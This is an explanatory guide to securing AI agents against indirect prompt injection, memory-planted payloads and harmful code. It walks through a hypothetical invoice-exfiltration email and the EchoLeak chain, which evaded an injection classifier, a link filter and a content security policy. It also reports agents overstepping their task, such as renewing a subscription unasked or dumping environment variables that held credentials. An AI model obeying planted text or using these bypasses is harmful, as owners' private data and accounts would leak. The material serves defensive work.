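# Securing AI agents that hold private data or credentials against hijacking, delayed payloads and harmful code

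## What an agent is and how text can take it over

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. A language model by itself only produces text, by predicting how a given passage continues. A tool is a function that the surrounding software carries out at the model's request, such as reading mail, running a command or sending a payment. Companies use agents to fix code, sort messages and search the web. Much of that work requires private data and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on an account).

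Agents also read untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the agent's owner or user could have written or altered, such as incoming mail, web pages, shared documents and comments in other people's code. Hijacking an agent means making it pursue an attacker's goal with its owner's access. An attacker may be able to do this by putting text where the agent will read it. The weakness has been public since 2022 and nobody has fixed it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that each compromised agents in a different way within about ten days in July 2026.

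### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is text giving the name of a function and the values to run it with. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

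Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent software, gives a short example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run and receives a report of three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and, when they pass, tells the user. The user didn't specify which lines to change, so the model worked that out from tool results, in this case the test report and the files. An agent that took no direction from what it read could not do this job, so a defence cannot simply forbid tool results from influencing the agent.

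A model's context is all the text it receives at one time. The Codex software resends the whole conversation with each request, and Bolin notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Whatever the agent read in its second step is still in the context at its fortieth, unless the software has replaced the history with a summary to save space. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. A sentence in a web page can therefore affect many successive decisions that no person reviews.

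### One sequence of tokens

Before any of this reaches the model, the software turns it into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The instructions, request, tool results and notes from memory all end up in one sequence. OpenAI's interface labels each item with a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents commonly have a further role for tool output, which the model is supposed to use as information and never follow as instructions. But the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. The model has learned in training to give them weight, and no separate mechanism forces it to.

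In an SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor types a database command into a form field, careless software pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine cannot read the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no place to apply such a defense because they only ever predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

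This failure can happen without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They instructed the model to summarise the mail and never to act on requests inside a message. In one friendly note about a team-building event, the writer asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it. A filter for malicious content would have had nothing to detect, because the note contained none.

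Zverev and colleagues also turned the missing boundary into a quantity. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and define its separation score as

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where *s* is the task, *d* the data and *x* a short extra instruction, the probe. D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs lie, and E averages over many examples. The score compares what the model does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when the probe sits in the instructions. A model that merely joins its two inputs end to end receives *s*, *x* and *d* in the same order both times, behaves identically and scores zero.

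Nobody can compute that average directly, so the team used probes whose answers are easy to detect in the output. For example, the model might have to judge whether a comment on a product launch is positive or negative, when the comment ends with an unrelated question about what to call a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of processing it as text. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they appear as data, counting only the probes it answers when they appear as instructions. Across 9,160 such examples, every model the team tested fell well short of high separation. Those models are old now, and their scores matter less than the definition, which applies to any model.

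*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) has the most direct evidence on why role labels fail to hold. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in each of five role labels, so that the classifiers would learn only the trace of the label. In a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. In one model, text written in the manner of a user but labelled as tool output registered as 88% user and 9% tool. The models were inferring who was speaking from the style of the text, which an attacker can control.

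In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack success rate, here the share of attempts in which the agent sent the data, rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. That result alone shows only a correlation, but in a separate test they reworded attack texts to keep the argument and remove the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

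Models do not obey every command they read. In another experiment, an agent with a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command. The plain command succeeded in 0 to 2% of 100 attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. A version that imitated a more trusted source succeeded in 56 to 70%. These were OpenAI models up to GPT-5, and the percentages will differ for newer ones. Training and filtering affect these rates, and the design of the surrounding system can limit what a successful attack achieves, but the input itself contains no boundary that these measures could simply enforce.

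### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the recruiter gets a corrupted score despite using the software normally. Indirect injection is the greater worry for anyone who runs an agent with access to private data, because the attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to get text into what the agent reads.

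Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company reported the flaw, which did not yet have a name, to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept it private until September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits that report to Jon Cefalu and the first public demonstration to Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to write something else, and the model followed it even after he added a long warning to his instructions that the text might contain such an order.

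Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name a day later. He traced the problem to developers of GPT-3 products joining the user's text to their own instructions, and compared it to SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, a model that would accept instructions and data through separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

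Early attacks mostly embarrassed their victims. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that September, and strangers soon got it to post threats against the president. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a more serious attack, in which the attacker never talks to the assistant, and named it indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 and an older model, with tools for search, mail, an address book and a simple memory, and planted instructions in material that the assistant would retrieve. In one demonstration, the assistant read a poisoned email and forwarded it to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it in turn. In another, it stored part of the attacker's text in its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then it followed the attacker's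 instructions again.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code, and the comparison still holds. Their evidence for the threats they listed was limited. They showed that each attack could work but did not measure how often it succeeded. Their mock assistant ran on prepared content, and their attack on code completion in GitHub Copilot, a real product, became much less effective when the planted text was inside a larger program.

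### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew of a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for their debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

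A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler could be tricked because it drew authority from both the system and the user. It was supposed to use the system's permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging output, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which permission to use. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, so a user can give the compiler a capability only for a file that the user may write.

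An agent is a deputy in the same position, since its credentials come from its owner while its directions come from everything in its context. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". In Hardy's compiler, an engineer could identify which line of code was writing which file and attach the right permission to each line. A language model's decision to act comes from one calculation over the whole sequence, in which the owner's words and a stranger's are mixed together. David C concludes that owners should try to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

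### One email, from inbox to hijack

Suppose a small firm runs an assistant of this kind. The assistant reads the firm's mail and any web pages its tasks lead it to. It holds a mail token, which lets it read and send mail from the firm's account, and a token for the firm's code repository. It can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on an office machine. It has persistent memory, which is text it stores in one session and reads in later ones. It also exchanges messages with other agents, such as a supplier's ordering agent and the firm's own bookkeeping agent.

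One morning the office manager asks the agent to summarise the overnight mail and list what needs an answer. One message appears to come from a supplier, and most of it is about revised delivery dates. But one paragraph contains a request, worded like any other office request, to send copies of recent customer invoices to a second address. That paragraph is the payload, the part of the attacker's text that is meant to affect the agent.

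1. The software assembles the context from the firm's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, some notes from memory and the manager's request. The model replies with a call to read the inbox.
2. The software makes the call with the mail token and appends the messages to the context, the supplier's among them. A label marks them as tool output.
3. The model receives the enlarged sequence, which now holds two requests in ordinary office English. If the label weighs enough, the model mentions the odd paragraph in its summary and the attack ends there. This time it handles the paragraph as part of the job and calls for a search of the mailbox for invoices.
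4. The software returns the invoices, and the model calls for an email to the second address with the invoices attached. The call is well formed and the token permits it, so the software sends the email.
5. With nothing left to call for, the model writes the summary. The manager reads an accurate account of the morning's mail.

Step 4 is exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. Every part of the system worked as designed. The mail server's records show the firm's assistant using the firm's own account, and the manager never opened the email. The attacker needed only the firm's email address and can try again. If each email had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred would succeed would be 87%.

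The firm's assistant is open to four classes of attack. In a leak within a session, the agent reads the payload and sends private data out before its task is over, as it did with the invoices. In a harmful-code attack, the payload leads the agent to run, install or write code that serves the attacker, and the assistant's shell and repository token give it ample means to do so. In an attack passed between agents, the payload travels in a message from one agent to the next, so one hijacked agent can be used to hijack others. A delayed payload takes effect only later, when a condition is met or a related task comes up. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the payload waits in persistent memory, the attacker needs only one successful write.

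## Deciding what the agent may read, hold and do

An owner cannot make a model immune to planted text, but can choose which accounts the agent can use, which tools it can call and whose writing it reads. Those choices limit what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent. The first task is to list the accounts, tools and sources.

### Taking the inventory

The list should cover what the agent can reach, which is often more than its task needs.

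1. List every source whose text can enter the agent's context, and beside each one everybody who can write to it. Error messages, tool descriptions and the agent's stored notes all count.
2. List every secret and data store within reach, including those the agent could open with a shell command or with a credential it finds along the way.
3. List every action that changes something or sends something outside the session. A web request counts, because the address can carry data.
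4. Trace each path that leads from a stranger's text to a secret, and from the secret to a place the stranger can read.

This table shows the results of the first three steps for the small firm's assistant, assuming that the public can file bug reports in the firm's code repository.

| Connection | Who can write what the agent reads there | Secrets and data within reach | Actions with outside effect |
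|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the firm's address | Correspondence, customer invoices, password-reset messages | Sending mail as the firm |
| Web | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | None | Requests to any address |
| Code repository | Staff, and outsiders who file bug reports | Private source code and any keys left in it | Changing code, posting public comments |
| Shell on the office machine | The author of any file or program on the machine | Files, saved passwords, the agent's own tokens | Running programs, deleting files, opening network connections |
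| Persistent memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text has influenced it | Notes on customers and past work | None directly |
| Other agents | The supplier's agent, the bookkeeping agent, and anyone who has hijacked either | Whatever the bookkeeping agent will disclose | Placing orders, requesting payments |

All six connections can bring in a stranger's words, five lead to something private, and five offer a way out. Since everything ends up in one context, any way in can combine with any secret and any way out, which makes 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 possible paths. Nobody needs to write out all of them. The firm should mark these first:

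| A stranger's text arrives in | It leads the agent to | The data leaves by |
|---|---|---|
| An email | Customer invoices in the mailbox | Mail to the attacker's address |
| An email | Tokens and passwords on the office machine | Mail, or a connection opened from the shell |
| A web page | Correspondence in the mailbox | A web request with the data in its address |
| A bug report | Private source code | A public comment |
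| A message from the supplier's agent | Invoices and prices for other customers | The reply to that agent |
| A note saved in an earlier session | Any of the above | Any of the above |

If the firm closes one way out, it removes 30 of the 150 paths, however cleverly an attacker words the email. A filter that looks for suspicious text can't guarantee that, so it makes sense to decide the agent's access first.

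OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, has a useful measure for deciding which agent to deal with first. This measure, the "maximum completed effect", is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. For the firm's assistant, that might be sending a stranger a copy of the whole mailbox and deleting the files on an office machine, because no step requires anyone's agreement.

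### The lethal trifecta

Tracing paths takes time, and security writers have proposed shorter tests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. If the owner removes any one of them, the theft fails. The owner can check for all three without predicting how a model will respond to a particular text.

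People can easily assemble the trifecta by accident. Access to a single mail account supplies all three parts. GitHub's official connector for agents also supplied them, because it let an agent read bug reports that anyone can file, access private repositories and publish proposed code changes. That connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching tools to agents. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from many sources without considering what the tools allow together.

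He also lists 14 earlier cases in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the channel that could send data out. People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them.

The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An attacker who wants to delete the firm's files needs neither access to private data nor a way to send data out.

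### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to some of this other damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

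Changing state means altering anything that persists, such as a file, a booking or a database record. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates each pair with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives an email like the one in the supplier example. With only [B] and [C], the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so the payload never enters its context. With [A] and [C], it can read any email but runs in a test environment with no real data. With [A] and [B], it reads the real inbox but can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

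Of these options, a limit on recipients protects the firm better than a limit on senders. The firm's malicious email appeared to come from a supplier, and a list of trusted senders would probably include suppliers. An attacker could get past that list by forging the supplier's address or breaking into its real account. With a limit on recipients, the attacker would need to read mail at an address the firm trusts.

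An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, and the software then permanently disables its ability to communicate before the agent gains access to internal systems. Communication has to be disabled before that access begins and stay disabled, because the agent may already have read a payload while browsing that could make it send data out.

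Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state. But in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and state change as safe. He pointed out that this combination can do harm even when the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a "sensitive system". If the term covers every system whose alteration would hurt someone, an agent that can delete office files already has property [B], and the rule applies to it. But an agent with no private data that can post publicly in the firm's name could still publish something defamatory on a stranger's instructions. An owner should therefore consider the worst action that each pair of properties allows, even when the agent has only two.

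### Damage that needs no outward channel

Even an agent that can't act can cause harm through the person who reads its answers. In David C's example, the recruiter's software only has to produce a corrupted score for the recruiter to reject the better candidate. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's response from the Rule of Two because it considers this a lower-consequence outcome. The consequences may be more serious for a firm that relies on an agent to screen contracts or payments.

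An agent can do harm even when it reads only trusted inputs and sends no data outside the company. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes records that investigators would need.

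Repeating a harmless action can also cause harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, and each restart passes inspection, but together the restarts keep the service offline. An inventory should therefore record how often the agent may take each action and on how many objects.

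### Memory as a fourth factor

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in January 2026, runs on people's own computers with access to their messages, files and passwords. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks argued in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) that persistent memory adds a fourth capability to the lethal trifecta. A payload would otherwise have to work in the session in which the agent reads it, but with memory, an instruction hidden in a forwarded greeting may still be available a week later, when the agent has a task or tool that makes it useful. According to the company, OpenClaw stored web text, its owner's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates.

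Palo Alto Networks reasoned from OpenClaw's design and did not measure any attacks, but Greshake and colleagues had already demonstrated the mechanism in 2023 with an attack that survived a reset. Unlike the other three capabilities, memory isn't required for theft. An agent without memory can still leak data in one session, whereas an agent without private data has nothing to leak, even if it has memory.

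Memory matters more for the Rule of Two, because Meta counts properties within a session. Suppose that on Monday the firm's assistant browses the web without access to the mailbox and saves a note. On Tuesday it loads the note while handling mail from trusted senders only, with permission to reply. Each session has two properties, but the note has brought a stranger's text into a session that can read private data and send messages. The owner should therefore count memory as an untrusted input whenever a session that read untrusted content could write to it.

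### Cutting access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. The agencies illustrate the risk of giving it more with a hypothetical purchasing agent. To avoid friction, its owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and they review its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all that access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

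Giving an agent a separate account is a sensible first step. The firm's assistant works from the main mailbox, which also receives password resets, so anyone who controls the assistant could take over other accounts. The firm could instead give the assistant its own mailbox and forward only the messages that need a summary. Staff could then tell the assistant's actions apart from their own in the logs, and suspend it without locking anyone out. The assistant could still misuse any message forwarded to it.

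Read-only tokens prevent unwanted changes. A mail token without permission to send would have blocked the email that leaked the invoices. It would not have prevented disclosure by another route, such as a web request, and nobody can undo a disclosure. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, so the owner has to check again after each update.

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and a fresh permission check at every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support agent checks permissions at start-up and stores the result. When an attacker later compromises one of its components, the agent still relies on the stored approval and gives the attacker access to account functions. But expiry offers little protection against a hijack during the task, because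 the token is still valid. In an emergency, the owner also has to both end the task and revoke the token, because ending the task may leave a valid token behind, and revoking the token may not stop work already under way.

A credential broker is a separate program that uses a credential on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model. The model requests an action, such as sending a message. The agent's software passes the request to the broker, which checks that the task allows the action, attaches the credential, makes the call and returns only the result. Since the credential never enters the context, the model cannot copy it into an email or save it to memory.

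Without a broker, the tokens may be left unprotected on disk. OpenClaw stores them in plain-text files and runs with all of its user's rights, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), a vendor's overview.

A broker prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. The supplier attack could have succeeded without the model seeing the mail token, because a broker with no rule about recipients would still have sent the invoices. OpenAI therefore recommends issuing a task token that records who requested the work and what it may involve, then exchanging it for a short-lived credential valid for only one resource and one action. This resembles the capabilities Hardy proposed for his compiler, which attach each permission to the file it covers. The software should fix the scope before the agent reads any untrusted content, so that an attacker's text can't influence it.

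### Secrets exposed without an attacker

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* recounts a case, reported by the security vendor NordLayer, in which an agent exposed production secrets during ordinary work. A quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to fetch an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from a configuration file. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

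The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks. Each time, it sent the contents to the external AI service that ran the model, as any agent sends its tool results to the model. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read at start-up, often including passwords) and exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

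NordLayer found the case with its own monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the story, and TechRadar cites no independent confirmation. The article also doesn't describe anyone misusing the passwords. But the sequence doesn't require unusual behaviour from the model, since its instructions sent it to a file that held too much. If a broker had held the GitLab token, the agent would have had no reason to open the file. Keeping the production passwords on another machine would also have put them out of reach of the later search.

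NordLayer reported a second incident, in which a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from internal documentation. An employee asked whether an API token, a key that lets software log in directly, would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted only the MCP connection, so the employee's account could still open the pages. Important restrictions should be set on the resource itself so that they apply to every route.

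### What remains after the cuts

The firm could replace its one assistant with three agents that do not share a memory:

| Agent | Reads | Holds | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser | Forwarded mail | A read-only token for its own mailbox | Write a summary for the manager |
| Web researcher | Any web page | No private data | Make web requests |
| Coding agent | The repository, and bug reports that staff have selected | A token for that repository | Propose changes, which staff review before merging |

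The coding agent keeps the shell, but in a sandbox that contains none of the firm's other files. No agent can now both read a stranger's email and send mail. The manager loses some convenience, because someone has to send the replies and carry questions from one agent to another. The mail summariser can still write a false summary, and the coding agent can still propose a harmful change if staff select a bug report that contains a payload.

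Limiting an agent's total activity during a task can reduce the remaining risk. Du and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Perplexity, built a monitor that blocks calls that break an explicit limit in the user's request, such as a named recipient. It also counts the task's tool calls, how many of those calls change something, and the tokens used. When a count exceeds the level that 95% of earlier harmless runs of similar tasks stayed within, the monitor holds the call and prompts the model to reconsider.

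On DTap, the hardest of their four test sets, the share of attacks in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it fell to 1.4% or less. One possible reason some attacks still succeeded on DTap is that the monitor returns a held call to the same model that the attacker may have influenced, and raises the threshold by half after each intervention. A firm could send the held call to a person instead, as Du and colleagues suggest for agents that work alongside a user.

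### When a person should approve

The agencies recommend requiring human approval for actions where an error would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. OpenAI adds payments and contact with customers to the actions that need approval. The agencies say that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and never the agent. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify its own request as routine.

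A spending limit will not catch every action that needs a person's approval. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The agent's permissions cover the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Such a commitment should go to a person even when the payment is small.

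The person must be able to see what they are approving. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The firm's manager would learn nothing about the theft from "Allow the assistant to use email?" A more useful request would be "Allow the assistant to send 40 customer invoices to an address the firm has never written to?" The software should take these details from the call itself, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description. The software should then execute exactly the call the person approved.

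Approval also comes too late for some harms. By the time the agent asks to send a message, it has already read the sensitive data and may have disclosed it by a route that required no approval.

People who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways a design that follows the Rule of Two can fail. Meta, OpenAI and the agencies give no figure for how often this happens. Some evidence supports human review, though it doesn't show how reliable reviewers are once they have approval fatigue. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute identified human review as critical to limiting the damage in one incident.

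The missing figure matters because it strongly affects the attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example, a hundred malicious emails gave the attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. If a reviewer independently catches nine in ten of the resulting requests, that chance falls to 18%. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to half, the chance is 63%. The firm should therefore keep approvals few enough for people to read, which is easier once it has removed access the agent doesn't need.

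Some vendors are moving away from frequent prompts. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans. In this mode, the agent can proceed without asking a person at each step. That may reduce fatigue, but an owner who relied on the prompts as a safeguard needs to check which actions still trigger them.

### Official guidance

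The six agencies are more cautious than most companies that sell agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. OpenAI accepts that agents will handle sensitive data and concentrates on limiting what they can do. By the agencies' standard, even the mail summariser may be unsuitable if it handles customers' invoices. The agencies say that until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

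In May 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, recommended giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time. It considers an agent unready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the centre published interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. CIR Magazine adds that the centre wants organisations to be able to shut an agent down quickly in an emergency. The centre was still preparing formal guidance, which will replace the August advice.

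In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published an analysis of responses on agent security. OpenAI refers readers to both. The agencies point to OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses, for a list of threats to compare with an inventory. OWASP now has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and the agencies caution that its older list for language models may not fully capture attacks unique to agents.

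The agencies recommend starting with limited access and expanding it in stages as evidence accumulates. OpenAI advises a new review whenever an agent gains a tool, a data source, more autonomy or a different place to run. Connecting the firm's mail summariser to a calendar would therefore call for a new review, because a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is another source of untrusted content, and an agent that can send invitations can again send data to outsiders.

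## Stopping a hijack that leaks data in a single session

Cutting an agent's access reduces what a hijacker can steal, but an agent with useful work to do will keep some private data and read some strangers' text. To steal that data within one session, an attacker needs five things to happen in order. The attacker places text where the agent may find it, the agent reads the text, the model takes up the attacker's goal, the agent gathers the data, and the data leaves. The theft fails if any of these links breaks. For the small firm's original assistant, which leaked invoices after reading a supplier's email, the links look like this:

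| Link | What the firm can see | What the firm can cut |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker places the text | Nothing, until the email arrives or the agent opens the page | Outsiders' ability to write to the agent's sources |
| The agent reads it | A record of each message, page and document that entered the context | Outside mail, in any session that also reads private files |
| The model changes its goal | At most, a tool call that the user's request doesn't explain | Nothing for certain, though training and injection detectors lower the odds |
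| The agent gathers data | Searches and file reads | Access to data the task doesn't need |
| The data leaves | Outgoing messages and network requests | Every destination that isn't on a fixed list |

The change in the agent's goal is the hardest step of the attack to prevent, because it happens inside the model. The firm has more control over where the data goes, since the data must be sent to some address and ordinary software can check that address against a list. Microsoft had such a list in 2025, but researchers found a way around it.

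### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, a security vendor's research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and describes it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot answers an employee's question by retrieving relevant material from the mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history and adding it to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, which Copilot may then retrieve.

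The attacker first had to get the email retrieved. Ravia assumes that the retrieval software represents each passage as a point in a mathematical space and picks the passages nearest to the question. An email about one subject would come up for only a few questions. Aim Labs sent one long email that repeated its instructions under headings on several routine office subjects, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. A defender with retrieval records could look for an outside email that keeps turning up for unrelated questions.

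Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The email got past it because the researchers had written the instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such an email inherently hard to detect because a colleague might send a similar request.

The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context. Copilot had already retrieved private material to answer the employee's own question, so a monitor watching for suspicious searches would have found none. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. The idea is close to Hardy's confused deputy, but Ravia argues that a narrower name helps engineers build narrower defences, as the term "stack overflow" did for an older kind of bug.

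*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email by itself. The data therefore had to leave in a web address. An address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and the server that receives the request can record that text. If Copilot's answer included a link to the attacker's server with a secret in the address, an employee who clicked the link would send the secret to the attacker. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only those written in the usual notation of Markdown, the formatting code it used. The filter missed links and images written in Markdown's other notations, and a browser loads images without a click.

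The browser still blocked the image because Microsoft's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load content from. The list for images had more than two dozen entries, mostly Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs searched it for a service that would forward a request. A SharePoint function would fetch outside content for a page, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to a site the attacker ran. A Microsoft Teams preview service had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy permitted, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

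The email also contained an instruction to its supposed recipient never to mention it, and Copilot left the email out of its list of sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question, but many ordinary questions would do. Ravia shows that the whole chain worked but gives no success rate. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and confirmed to Aim Labs that no customers had been affected.

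Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to do concrete damage. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair. Ravia says earlier attacks required the user to point the assistant at malicious material, or could take only limited data. But the data left by a familiar route, an image loaded from an address the model wrote. If the page had never loaded such images, the Teams service would have been no use to the attacker.

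Microsoft could also have kept outside email away from internal documents. Reddy and Gujral report that its patches apparently added an option to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, but an assistant that ignores customers' emails cannot answer questions about them. Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging external text so that the model treats it as having no authority, though the evidence on role labels gives little reason to rely on tags alone. Ravia says that no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack. Buyers should therefore ask the vendor what an assistant's interface loads automatically and from where.

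### Demonstrations on other products

At the Black Hat USA conference in 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on several companies' agents. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes hijacking ChatGPT sessions using only the victim's email address, then reaching the victim's Google Drive. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn* reports that the attack also planted malicious memories that could compromise later sessions, and that agents made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked entire customer databases.

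Some of the text arrived through systems that a company might consider internal. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that manipulated tickets in Jira, a system for tracking bugs and requests, led the coding agent Cursor to extract API keys. A company that treats Jira as an internal source needs to check who can file tickets.

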